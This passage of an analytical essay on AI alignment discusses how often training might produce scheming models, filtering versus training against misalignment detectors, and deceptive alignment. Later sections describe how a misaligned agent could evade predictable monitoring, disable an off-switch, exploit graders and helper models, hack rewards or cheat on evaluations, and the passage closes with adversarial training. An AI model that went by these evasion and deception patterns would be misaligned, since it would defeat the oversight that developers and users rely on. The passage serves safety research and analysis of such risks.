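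Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The commenter's point seems right. A weighted count is an estimate of Q(B) and is no better than its weights. The experiments comparing SGD with random sampling give some idea of the weights for accurate and inaccurate classifiers, but not for models that give the same answers but have different aims.

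Success at generalising may also be a poor guide to aims, because it results partly from selection. For decades, researchers have kept the methods that did well on new examples and dropped the rest. They can't select methods for producing the right aims in the same way if a model with the wrong aims gets the same test score.

The argument continued in the comments on the 2026 post, where one commenter said that friendly goals make up a small part of almost any space of goals, unless someone builds the space around human values. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to biology. Of the possible DNA strings that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence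 the further it is from how developers train these systems. This is more defensible than Belrose and Pope's claim that counting provides none.

Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are both estimates of how often training would produce a schemer, though Carlsmith's applies to a narrower class of systems. Neither estimate requires SGD to be an adversary. If 99% of the models SGD might produce were misaligned, a developer should expect a misaligned one, just as someone drawing at random from a bag of 99 black marbles and one white should expect black. A technique that halved the share of black marbles would halve the risk of drawing one, but not if someone were looking into the bag to pick a black one.

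In one of Carlsmith's arguments, training does favour schemers. Suppose a model understands its situation but its goal does not yet earn the maximum reward. Carlsmith considers whether the easiest way for SGD to raise the reward would be to turn the model into a schemer, because schemer-like goals are so common that one is likely to be nearby. He doubts this because SGD moves in small steps and a partly formed scheming strategy may earn no reward, and because earlier training has probably brought the model close to the intended goal. Even if the argument succeeds, this is proxy selection, because SGD could still find a high-scoring model if every schemer were removed. A better training signal or a different starting point could therefore lower the rate of schemers.

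### Tests that reject bad models

Developers do not release whatever training produces. They test it first, and a test changes which models reach the public. Suppose that 10% of trained models are bad, and that a test catches 90% of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The test rejects 90 of the bad ones, so 910 models pass, of which 10 are bad:

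share of bad models among those that pass = 10 / 910 ≈ 1.1%

The test has made bad models about nine times rarer, but the remaining ones are all of a kind it misses, so running it again would remove none of them. An independent test that also catches 90% of bad models would leave one among 901 models, or 0.11%, while a test that misses the same kind would leave all ten.

Testing raises the share of undetectable bad models only slightly, from 1% to about 1.1%, because a filter that keeps 91% of the candidates multiplies the probability of each survivor by 1/0.91, or about 1.1. A stricter filter could raise that share much further, for the same reason that a quantilizer with a smaller q has a higher selection strength.

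### Tests that train the model

The 1.1% is correct only if the test was not used in training. MacDermott (2025) explains why in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. In his example, only 10% of models are aligned. An aligned model passes the test 90% of the time and a misaligned one 10% of the time. He also assumes the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that every misaligned model that fails it is very close, in parameter space, to a misaligned model that passes.

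If the developers train models until one passes the test, and throw the others away, the passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule, since 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass. If they add a penalty to the loss for failing the test, the chance is probably still about 10%, because training can remove the penalty by moving a failing model to a nearby one that passes but is just as misaligned. MacDermott says that the 50% follows from his assumptions, whereas the 10% is a judgement about what SGD would do.

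He compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, so whoever succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize on it, and the first person to walk past looks up the answer. Both use the same test, but Bob's candidates could change in response to it before taking it.

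The calculation relies on the rate at which bad models pass, and developers measured that rate on models that had not been trained on the test. With 10% bad models, and good models that always pass, the possible results include these:

| Effect of training on the test | Bad models before the final test | Bad models that pass it | Share bad among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because developers use it only as a filter | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
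| More of the bad models pass | 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| All the bad models pass | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Half of the bad models become good, and the rest pass | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 95% of the bad models become good, and the rest pass | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

The last two rows reflect a reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, which disputes the idea that developers should always keep the test out of training. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

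odds of aligned after passing = (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes) × odds of aligned before the test

Training on the test can worsen the fraction but improve the odds before the test, and only the product of the two matters. For example, a test that a finished model could easily fool might still steer an early, weaker model towards good values that it later keeps. In the table, training on the test beats filtering if it reduces the share of bad models to below about 1.1%.

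The reply is right that neither policy always wins, but the developers would find it hard to tell which row of the table applied to them. In the last three rows every model passes, so the test results are identical whether 10% or 0.5% of the models are bad. To find out which, the developers would need another test that had not influenced training.

In practice, filtering and training are not fully separate. Developers use the results of one run to choose the methods for the next, so some information about the test gets into the search. MacDermott acknowledges this, but says that people overfit to validation data much less than to training data. The n-fold bound may explain why, since it applies to a search that tries independent ideas and keeps the best, but not to gradient descent.

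Filtering also works less well if the runs tend to succeed or fail together. A comment on MacDermott's post points out that alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that 19% of runs produce an aligned model in the easy case and 1% in the hard case, which still averages 10%. If developers repeat the process until a model passes, that model is aligned 68% of the time in the easy case and 8% in the hard case, for an average of 38% instead of 50%. After ten failures in a row, the hard case is much more likely, and a model that passes on the eleventh try has only about a 25% chance of being aligned.

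The number of failures a company can afford also matters. The reply to MacDermott considers runs that cost $10 billion each, and suggests using a good test on disposable runs to find out which training methods to abandon. Filtering achieves little if aligned models are very rare or the test is weak. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of models are aligned and are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

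This doesn't make SGD an adversary, but it does mean that the relevant rate for Shlegeris's argument is the share of models that are bad after every stage of selection, including the stages developers added for safety.

### Many runs and high stakes

A small risk per training run can still become a large one. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad model, and the runs are independent, then over 1,000 runs

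chance of at least one bad model = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

and over 10,000 runs it is 63%. If the runs share a method, the risk takes a different form. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the method is flawed and that a flawed method always produces a bad model. The chance of at least one bad model is then still 1 in 10,000 after 1,000 runs, but if it happens, all 1,000 models are bad. The expected number of bad models is 0.1 in both cases. Independent failures are more likely to occur but leave good models to fall back on.

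Repeating training runs is more dangerous when developers continue until they get a particular result. Suppose they retrain until a model reaches some level of skill, and one run in 1,000 produces a good model that reaches it, while one in 10,000 produces a bad model that does. The model they keep then has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being bad.

A single model can also go through many rounds of training. Westover and Khandelwal, who worked on a post about "alignment drift" for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, think AI systems are more likely to become misaligned the more often they are modified. How high the risk rises depends on whether later modifications can also repair a bad model. If each modification has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a good model bad and a 1 in 100 chance of making a bad one good, the probability that the model is bad levels off at about 1%. If nothing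 ever repairs a bad model, that probability reaches 9.5% after 1,000 modifications and continues to rise.

Rare bad models can also matter because of how much damage they would do. If a bad model would do a million times as much damage as an ordinary fault, a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one has the same expected damage as 100 ordinary faults.

Frequency still matters in these calculations. If the chance per run were one in a quadrillion instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance over 1,000 runs would be one in a trillion, and few people would change their plans because of it. A developer who knew only that bad models exist could not tell these cases apart. High stakes make very small probabilities important, but nobody can measure such probabilities by training models and counting the bad ones. A developer would need about 30,000 runs without a bad model to be 95% confident that the rate is below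 1 in 10,000.

### Models that affect their own training

Shlegeris's second premise concerns models that training never produces, but a training run produces many models before the final one. Each update depends on how the current model behaves. If one of these intermediate models understood this and had aims of its own, it might behave in whatever way would preserve them, and the final model would then depend partly on that earlier model's aims.

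Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment, which also apply here. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update, since otherwise the changes training makes to it would not matter to that objective. It must represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some representation of what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, since otherwise waiting would gain it nothing. A model could meet this third condition even if its expectation were wrong. Hubinger and colleagues separate the question of whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

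A model that met the conditions would be a strategic adversary. Hubinger and colleagues classify deceptive alignment as a case of adversarial Goodhart, in which the model is the agent with different goals and the training process is the regulator. SGD would work as before, but the model would also influence the result.

A model may not be able to protect its aims in this way. Carlsmith points out that training keeps adjusting a model that already performs well, and that these adjustments might change its goals, especially if the goals are a tangle of habits and impulses rather than a separate component. A goal that has no effect on behaviour during training could also drift. Developers also have some control over when a model comes to understand its situation. Until it does, training penalises unwanted goals whenever they lower the reward. Carlsmith sees this as a real opportunity, but warns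 that developers may not cover enough cases or know when the model has reached that understanding, and that a model trained to predict text may already be close to it.

If this kind of influence is possible, some of the repair in the drift example doesn't happen. An intermediate model that training would normally have corrected survives, so the rate at the end of training can be closer to 9.5% than to 1%. Shlegeris's argument still applies to the first appearance of such a model, because nothing protects it before it exists. After that, the chance that training ends with a misaligned model also depends on what the intermediate model can do, not just on how many misaligned models SGD might have found.

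### Evidence about the rate

Both 25% and 0.1% are personal judgements, not counts. Experiments have shown that training can produce bad behaviour, but they less often measure how common it is. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes an experiment in which his team added 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, to a model's training data. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. A person checking the facts one at a time would have found nothing alarming. But the researchers chose the facts to produce this effect, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary data does the same.

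A comment under Belrose and Pope's essay describes a more ordinary case of training, in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a video game agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough for it to learn the intended aim, although countless other aims would also have fitted the mixed episodes. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that the number of conceivable aims is a poor guide to what training selects. It is weak evidence about scheming, though, because such an agent could not have understood that it was in training.

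Even good measurements are easy to misread, because "frequency" can mean either the share of training runs that produce a misaligned model or the share of a single model's answers that are harmful. If a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, we can't conclude that 10% of runs produce such a model. It could be one run in a thousand, or every run that uses the same data.

To estimate the share of training runs that produce a misaligned model, researchers would have to repeat ordinary training many times and reliably recognise the misaligned models. Schemers are the hardest to recognise because they behave well when tested. If researchers could detect them and found none in 30 runs, they could rule out rates above about 10% with 95% confidence. That would make Carlsmith's 25% estimate look too high, provided the systems matched his description. Supporting Belrose and Pope's 0.1% would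 take about 3,000 runs without a schemer.

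## When the trained system does its own searching

Estimates such as Carlsmith's 25% concern which system training produces, not what that system does once it can search for plans of its own. In a 2023 comment on Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reader suggested that security specialists, unlike most software engineers, deal with a system that is "thinking back". They therefore have to ask how something that reacts to a design might get around it, not just how the design might work. The commenter felt that Pope had counted malicious users as the only intelligence involved and had overlooked the AI's own.

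Pope answered that the laws of training do not reason about how to counter developers. A misaligned AI would, and a security mindset would then be appropriate. The commenter agreed with both points but thought that most choices of loss and training data lead to a misaligned AI, so developers need a security mindset to choose well. Pope disagreed, and thought that developers had already made enormous progress, mostly by using large pretrained models. He cited experiments in which language models with little pretraining learned shallow shortcuts from a small set of examples, while models with more pretraining learned broader rules from the same examples.

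Those experiments are reasonable evidence that pretraining affects which of several equally accurate solutions a model learns. Because they tested rules of language, they are weak evidence about the aims of a system that plans. The commenter's use of "most" relies on a counting argument, which has the usual weakness that developers don't pick losses and datasets at random.

### Two levels of reasoning

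What they agree on amounts to a position with two levels. Which system training produces is a question for average-case reasoning, because nothing is choosing the outcome in order to defeat the developers. What a misaligned system would do is a question for worst-case reasoning, because such a system might choose its actions for their chance of getting past the safeguards. The two levels meet in one product:

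chance of undetected harm = chance that the system is misaligned × chance that the safeguards miss what it does

Suppose the first factor is 1%, and the safeguards missed 1% of harmful actions in tests where the harm was accidental. Multiplying the two gives a risk of one in 10,000. But a misaligned system that can recognise which harmful actions the safeguards miss will choose one of those. The second factor is then close to 100%, and the risk is close to 1%, about a hundred times higher.

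Worst-case reasoning about the second factor doesn't make the first factor larger. A developer who halves the chance of producing a misaligned system still halves the risk. But when an intermediate model influences its own training, worst-case reasoning also applies to part of the training run.

### Capability, knowledge and motive

Setting the second factor to 1 assumes that the misaligned system has the ability and motive to defeat the safeguards and knows enough about them to do it.

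A system's capability includes the resources it has to look for a weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a range from a system limited to its own network's ordinary computations to one with access to a large computing cluster. A system at the low end may be unable to find an existing flaw, or to carry out a plan it has found.

The effect of knowledge is easy to see in a simple case. Suppose a company reviews a random 5% of an agent's actions, and a misaligned agent needs 50 harmful actions to get what it wants. If it knows nothing about the reviews and simply goes ahead, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of those actions is

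1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

An agent that knows about the reviews but can't predict them might wait for an opportunity where one harmful action is enough. The chance of catching it then falls to 5%. If the reviews aren't really random and the agent can tell which actions the company will check, the chance is zero. The company can prevent this by choosing which actions to review with a good random number generator. Keeping the agent from knowing that reviews exist would be much harder, because language models learn from human text that includes published research on safeguards.

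A system can have a motive to work against people without being hostile to them. *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses the example of a system whose task is to fetch coffee. The system can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The same reasoning applies to almost any task, which is why many researchers expect different goals to lead to similar conflicts, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

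The strength of a system's motive to defeat a safeguard depends on its goal. A chatbot whose only goal is approval from the person in the current conversation gains little by defeating next month's audit, though it may still lie to that person. Misalignment alone therefore does not justify assuming the worst about every safeguard, and a developer has to work out which safeguards obstruct a particular system's goal.

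### A planner that is not hostile

In another 2023 discussion, someone asked why the safety properties of powerful AI should need to withstand adversarial pressure. They understood why a public chatbot would need this, because some users deliberately try to break it. But to them, imagining a system that tries to break its own safety seemed to assume that its designers had already failed.

One answer was that the pressure comes from the system's own planning. Many agent designs contain a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good an outcome is, and a world model, which predicts the result of each action. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the world model, scores the predicted outcomes with the value function, and picks the highest-scoring sequence. If the value function greatly overrates some strange outcomes, the planner will tend to find them, even though no part of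 the system has harm as a goal.

Suppose a robot is planning how to clean a kitchen, and its value function scores each plan by the predicted view from its camera. Plans that clean the kitchen get accurate scores, and the best of them is worth 8 points if the robot considers ten plans and 9 points if it considers 5,000. But one plan in 1,000 is a cover-up, such as draping a cloth over the dirty dishes, which scores 12 points and cleans nothing.

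| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a cover-up | Average score of the chosen plan | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.04 | 7.92 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 11.98 | 0.06 |

The person who gave this answer concluded that developers must treat planners as adversaries. By the removal test, though, this planner is a proxy selector, because it would still score 9 if every cover-up were impossible. The larger search ends with the first dirty kitchen covered up either way, but the distinction matters for the repair. Correcting the value function's error would make this robot clean properly, whereas a robot that wanted the kitchen dirty would look for another way to keep it dirty.

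Someone else replied that the planner is a tool that the rest of the agent uses, and that an agent with roughly the right values has no reason to use it in a way that exposes its own errors. For this to hold in the table's example, the robot would have to compare the two searches by how much cleaning they would lead to, in which case it prefers the smaller one, by 7.92 to 0.06. If it compares them by the average score they would produce, it prefers the larger one, by 11.98 to 8.04. It can compare them by cleaning without knowing which plans are cover-ups, as long as it knows that about one plan in 1,000 is badly overrated and cares about the kitchen more than about the score.

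The robot could also search widely but ignore any plan that scores above 10, because ordinary cleaning never scores so high. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is a subtler cover-up that scores 9.5. With 5,000 plans, the robot now chooses a cover-up only 4.9% of the time, and the average real value is about 8.6, better than with the small search. With 500,000 plans, if honest ones still score no more than about 9, it chooses a subtle cover-up 99.3% of the time. The rule therefore lets the robot search a hundred times as many plans before the same problem returns. Arbital uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for this pattern, in which blocking one bad plan leads a system to the most similar plan that is still open.

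Pope makes a related argument from human behaviour. He thinks that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Pope argues that we should instead ask whether a person or an AI steers towards or away from situations that break its values. People avoid torture, and ChatGPT does not turn ordinary conversations into attempts to break its own rules. When Pope asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 about such attacks in 2023, their answers suggested that the models would rather avoid them, though he acknowledges that they could not yet make themselves more resistant.

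This is a good argument against requiring perfect robustness, but it is less reassuring about planners. A person steering away from torture can recognise it as a threat, whereas the robot's cover-ups look to it like unusually good plans. The robot can avoid them only by distrusting the plans it rates most highly. People sometimes do this, for instance by refusing an investment because the promised return is too high, but fraud is common enough to show that they often don't.

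### Systems that want a high grade

A robot that wants a clean kitchen would benefit from a list of its value function's mistakes, but one that only wants a high score could use the same list to choose a cover-up. Some proposals for aligned AI would deliberately create a system that only wants a high score. They divide the system into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them, and they try to make the actor care only about the grader's output.

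Critics argue that such a design fails even when the designers get the actor they wanted. An actor that cares only about the grade will choose a plan that fools the grader over an honest plan that gets a lower grade. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and some long plans would probably fool any grader that people can build. For example, if a grader consults human judges, a plan could mislead or impair the judges. The critics add that the same failure can occur with a simple goal, since a very capable actor could fool a grader of flower planting as well as a grader of human happiness. This suggests that the design causes the failure, rather than the complexity of human values.

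The argument against graders applies even when the actor doesn't tamper with anything, because a grader that works as built and has a secure channel may still be wrong about a plan. The best-known case that does involve tampering concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that maximises the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter expected the operators to guide AIXI by controlling that number, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that it would get more reward by seizing the channel.

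One proposed remedy is to improve the grader along with the actor, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. This is true when the actor is trying to solve the problem, but it may not be when the actor knows how the grader decides and designs the plan around the grader's mistakes. Another remedy is to cap the grade, so that a plan that exploits those mistakes can't score higher than a good one. Bad plans may reach the cap too, and then the result depends on how the actor chooses among tied plans.

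The most serious objection is that every agent has to compare its options. A robot that cares about cleanliness still has to estimate which plan leads to more of it, and that estimate can be wrong in the same way as a grader's. The critics accept that no agent avoids this problem completely, but they think its severity varies a great deal. A person choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood and lose a month, but someone whose only purpose is to find the plan they would rate most highly, out of all possible plans, is likely to make a very large mistake.

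The difference is partly one of degree, as in the robot's searches over ten plans and 5,000. It is also one of direction, because only the agent that wants the grade has a reason to look for the grader's errors. For an agent that values the real outcome, learning about an error makes the plan less attractive. This suggests that the critics are right about actors that want only the grade, but that their argument gives much less reason to worry about an agent that makes modest use of imperfect estimates.

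It leaves open whether ordinary training produces actors of the first kind. Developers often use graders during training, and the critics don't object to that in itself. A system that earned high grades by cleaning might come to care about cleaning, grades, or something that went along with both.

### Not running the search

According to Arbital, a highly advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. Developers who don't want a system to use the internet should first try to build one that wouldn't use it even with a connection, and then disconnect it anyway. The disconnection is a backup, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. The shell is there in case the core melts, but operators don't plan to let the core melt just because the shell will hold.

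This extends Yudkowsky's advice against running a search that would hurt the designers if it found something. Designers whose main safeguard is a disconnected computer are relying on a search for a way out to find nothing, and they can only rule out the routes they have thought of. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to avoid this. Either the system's aims are good enough that its search can safely succeed, or the system does not search in that area at all. Making a dangerous search come up empty is the fallback. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky applies the rule to safeguards. He wants anyone who proposes one to ask immediately how to keep it from setting the system against its operators.

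A small calculation shows why this is difficult with an off-switch. Suppose a system gets 1 point for fetching coffee and 0 if someone switches it off first, and there is a 20% chance that someone will. The system averages 0.8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables the switch with a 0.01-point penalty, so it disables the switch.

The designers could also give the system 1 point for shutting down. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1 and disabling it 0.99, so the system leaves it alone. But the system gains nothing from keeping the switch working. If a wire comes loose and repairing it would lose 0.01 points, the system won't repair it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 1.1, shutting down scores higher than fetching coffee, and the system has an incentive to press the switch itself or provoke someone into pressing it.

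Arbital describes the same problem. A system with the goal of preserving the switch still has an incentive to keep people from pressing it. If the goal is for the switch to be pressed whenever people wish to press it, the system has an incentive to influence their wishes. A system that must shut down when someone presses the switch may build a second system to fetch the coffee. Keeping the system from thinking about the switch is also difficult, because a good general model of the world will tend to include it.

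Arbital concludes that searches people want tend to contain searches they don't want, and that nobody knows in general how to have one without the other. This is the main objection to the principle as practical advice, because the principle describes what a good design would be like but not how to build one.

The principle also needs an exception for testing. DeepMind searched for cases in which a simulated figure fell over, and the search was useful because it found some. Those falls hurt nobody, so the principle should apply only to searches whose success would do real damage. A developer who tests a capable system by letting it attack its own safeguards needs to be certain whether a successful attack would do such damage.

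Developers also can't yet reliably check what goals a system has or which searches take place inside it, so they may wrongly believe they have built one that does not look for ways out. Arbital therefore keeps the fallbacks, but treats any use of them as a shock that should send the designers back to find the false assumption. That only works if the fallback detects the attempt to get out. Developers need to test fallbacks against something that is trying to defeat them, because a fallback's record with well-behaved systems provides almost no evidence of how it would perform against an adversary.

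### When a system exploits its helpers

Many safety methods use a helper AI system to train or check a main one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the nonprofit research organisation FAR AI, examines when the main system would exploit the helper. It rates several methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper, and describes these ratings as subjective.

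| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is strongest where the helper supplies the training signal. The researchers think this is why reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted, is so common. Scalable oversight, in which people use AI helpers to judge work they couldn't judge alone, has the same problem. The helpers make it harder for the main system to trick a person, but they can't stop an answer that fools both the person and the helper.

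In imitation learning, training only pushes the model to match examples of human behaviour. The nearest equivalent to exploiting a grader is fitting the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. But a pure imitator can't get much beyond human level. Iterated amplification tries to overcome this limit by having an imitator send sub-questions to copies of itself. The imitator has little incentive to look for sub-questions that would make its copies fail, and a reason to avoid them. But it may have accurate information about its own weaknesses, and a single bad answer could spread through all the questions that depend on it.

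Although auditing tools check a model without training it, FAR AI's researchers rate the model's incentive to fool them as medium, partly because developers act on the results. A model with long-term aims that understands its situation might also have an incentive to pass a final inspection. Fooling the tools would be hard, since the model would have only partial information about the test, could not practise on it, and would have only indirect control over the parameters that some tools examine.

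The "adversary" may be only SGD, so "incentive" can mean two things here. For SGD, it means that the loss falls when the helper makes a mistake. SGD has no information about the helper beyond the training signal, but it gets an enormous number of tries. This incentive disappears if developers remove the helper from training. For a system that plans, "incentive" means that the system expects to gain something by deceiving the helper. Such a system may get only one try, but it can reason about the helper in advance, and removing the helper from training does not remove its reason to deceive. A developer who sees a helper being fooled needs to know whether SGD or the system's own planning is responsible.

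All of this assumes that helpers have flaws to exploit. FAR AI's researchers argue that they do, based partly on their own attacks on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. More search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked at search levels far above those needed for superhuman play. So a helper can be excellent at its job and still have serious weaknesses, and searching longer doesn't necessarily make up for errors in evaluation. But the researchers built the opponent to find those weaknesses, so the result is evidence of what an adversary can do and provides no estimate of how often a main system would behave like one.

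The researchers estimate a 20% chance that someone solves this problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. By "solves" they mean only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. They therefore favour safety methods that would still work with flawed helpers.

### When an agent cheats on a test

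The person who blamed planners in the 2023 discussion made an exception for language models. They had no planner at the time, so only outside attackers could push them into failure. Companies now use language models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and evaluators can observe how these agents treat the programs that score them.

A test may greatly overstate an agent's skill if the agent can pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose an evaluator measures the length of task that an agent completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. If the agent's success rate drops by 10 percentage points each time the length doubles, an evaluator who mistakes cheating for success in 10% of attempts would think that the agent could do tasks twice as long as it really can.

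Cheating of this kind would fit the account of planners that find a grader's errors, but it would not show how the agent came to cheat. The agent may have worked out during the task that cheating would earn a higher score, or it may have repeated behavior that training had rewarded.

These explanations call for different precautions. If honest work is an easier way to pass, an agent that cheats because it wants a high score has less reason to cheat, but one that cheats out of habit may continue.

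## Searching for failing inputs and waiting for them

To find out whether an agent will cheat or do something worse, a developer can either run it on many ordinary inputs and wait for a failure, or search for an input that causes one. Waiting is simpler, but people easily conclude too much from a test without failures.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer tests 3,000 inputs, drawn at random from those that users send, and sees no failures. By the same calculation as for the self-driving car's test miles, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures in a billion uses.

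Smaller tests cannot rule out far higher error rates. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an automated evaluator wrongly accepted none of 20 components, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 13.9% on its false-positive rate. The evaluator passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance the researchers had set in advance, but they warn that passing does not mean it has no false positives.

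Some published zeros don't support a calculation like this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One result from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, and in a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can be treated as a number of independent trials. A 0% reported without the number of trials might also be a small figure rounded down. The paper examined only one document per developer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

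A clean record is also weaker evidence when the failure rate in question is smaller. If a system fails once in a billion uses, it has a 99.9997% chance of passing 3,000 tests, and a system that never fails has a 100% chance, so passing barely helps distinguish them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalizes this point. For any fixed way of scoring answers and any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result from independent trials is uninformative, however varied the prompts. A stricter scoring rule can help, because counting borderline answers as harmful raises the rate being measured.

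Developers may also keep testing until the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary 95% limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid no matter when they stop testing. The limit still assumes that each test is an independent draw from one distribution. As with the crashing program, even a proven failure rate of one in a trillion would not establish how the system behaves in the worst case.

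### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether this gap matters depends partly on how much damage one failure can do. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes low-stakes settings, where good average performance is enough, from high-stakes ones, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

In a low-stakes setting, serious harm requires a great many bad decisions, so developers can cope with changing inputs by retraining. If spammers change their wording and 5,000 messages get past a filter, the company can label those messages and train on them. The main remaining difficulty is finding a training signal that rewards the right behaviour. Christiano proposes the low-stakes setting as an easier problem whose solution might help with the harder one. He does not expect real AI systems to be fully low-stakes.

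Retraining doesn't help if the first failure does irreversible damage or disables whatever would have corrected the system. *Learning with catastrophes* therefore scores a learning algorithm by two numbers, the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if none occurs. It compares the algorithm with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, and assumes that such a policy exists. A single average could hide a rare catastrophe. If a system earns 1 point per task and loses 1,000 points in a catastrophe that happens once in a million tasks, its average is about 0.999 points per task, and few developers would notice a drop of 0.001.

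### Three techniques for the worst case

In 2018 Christiano described three techniques for improving worst-case performance. He was mainly concerned with failures in which a model uses its abilities to actively cause harm, rather than ordinary mistakes. He assumed an overseer more capable than the model, who could recognise such a failure when shown one.

In adversarial training, the first technique, developers search for inputs that make the model fail and then train the model on them, but the search can miss some. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. Searching a thousand times as long then finds only about ten more failures. If the model encounters a thousand times as many situations in the world as it did during the developers' search, about ten failures will appear that they never saw.

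Verification aims to prove that no input causes a failure, so it does not depend on a search happening to find one. But the proof needs a formal statement of what counts as a failure, and nobody can write one for "does something catastrophic". Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, which partly moves the problem to that model. A commenter objected that each overseer judgement takes a lot of work, and that existing verification methods might need orders of magnitude more of them than training does. Christiano replied that the extra work could be modest if the property is easy to satisfy, for example if every model has a close neighbour that satisfies it. This is possible, but it has to be shown for the property that matters.

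With transparency, developers look inside the model to see what it is computing. Christiano compares them to aliens who have bred humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans might solve every problem in tests, but aliens who looked inside their heads would see that they do so only out of fear and are waiting to escape. He suggests the task is manageable because training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. The parts behind a clever and harmful act should therefore be active on the training data, where developers can study them.

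The objection is that developers have no guarantee that their tools reveal every failure in a form the developers can understand. Training against the failures the tools reveal could leave only the ones they miss, as with any test used in training. Christiano advises anyone who doubts their tools to treat a discovered catastrophic failure as a near miss and rethink the project.

### Adversarial training as a formula

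Ordinary training minimises the average loss. For image classifiers, adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing the example slightly:

minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of [ max over permitted changes d of loss(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice, gradient ascent on the pixels approximates the inner maximum, and SGD then lowers the resulting loss. The formula averages over training images and takes the worst case only over small changes to each one.

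A high-stakes setting has no natural limit on the changes, because any input that causes a catastrophe counts. The objective becomes

minimise over θ: max over all inputs x of harm(θ, x)

This is a good description of the goal, but nobody can compute the maximum. A search returns the most harmful input it found, which may be much less harmful than the worst one. A model can therefore look robust because the attack was weak.

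Some failing inputs are practically impossible to construct. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads a document with a valid digital signature from a particular bank. Testers without the bank's secret key can't produce the document, but the bank can. Relaxed adversarial training deals with this by giving the attacker more options than real inputs. The attacker might describe a situation without constructing it, or directly change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In the second version, testers don't need to forge the signature if they can find the activations that represent "this signature is valid". The objective is then

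minimise over θ: max over activations z in a set Z of harm(θ, z)

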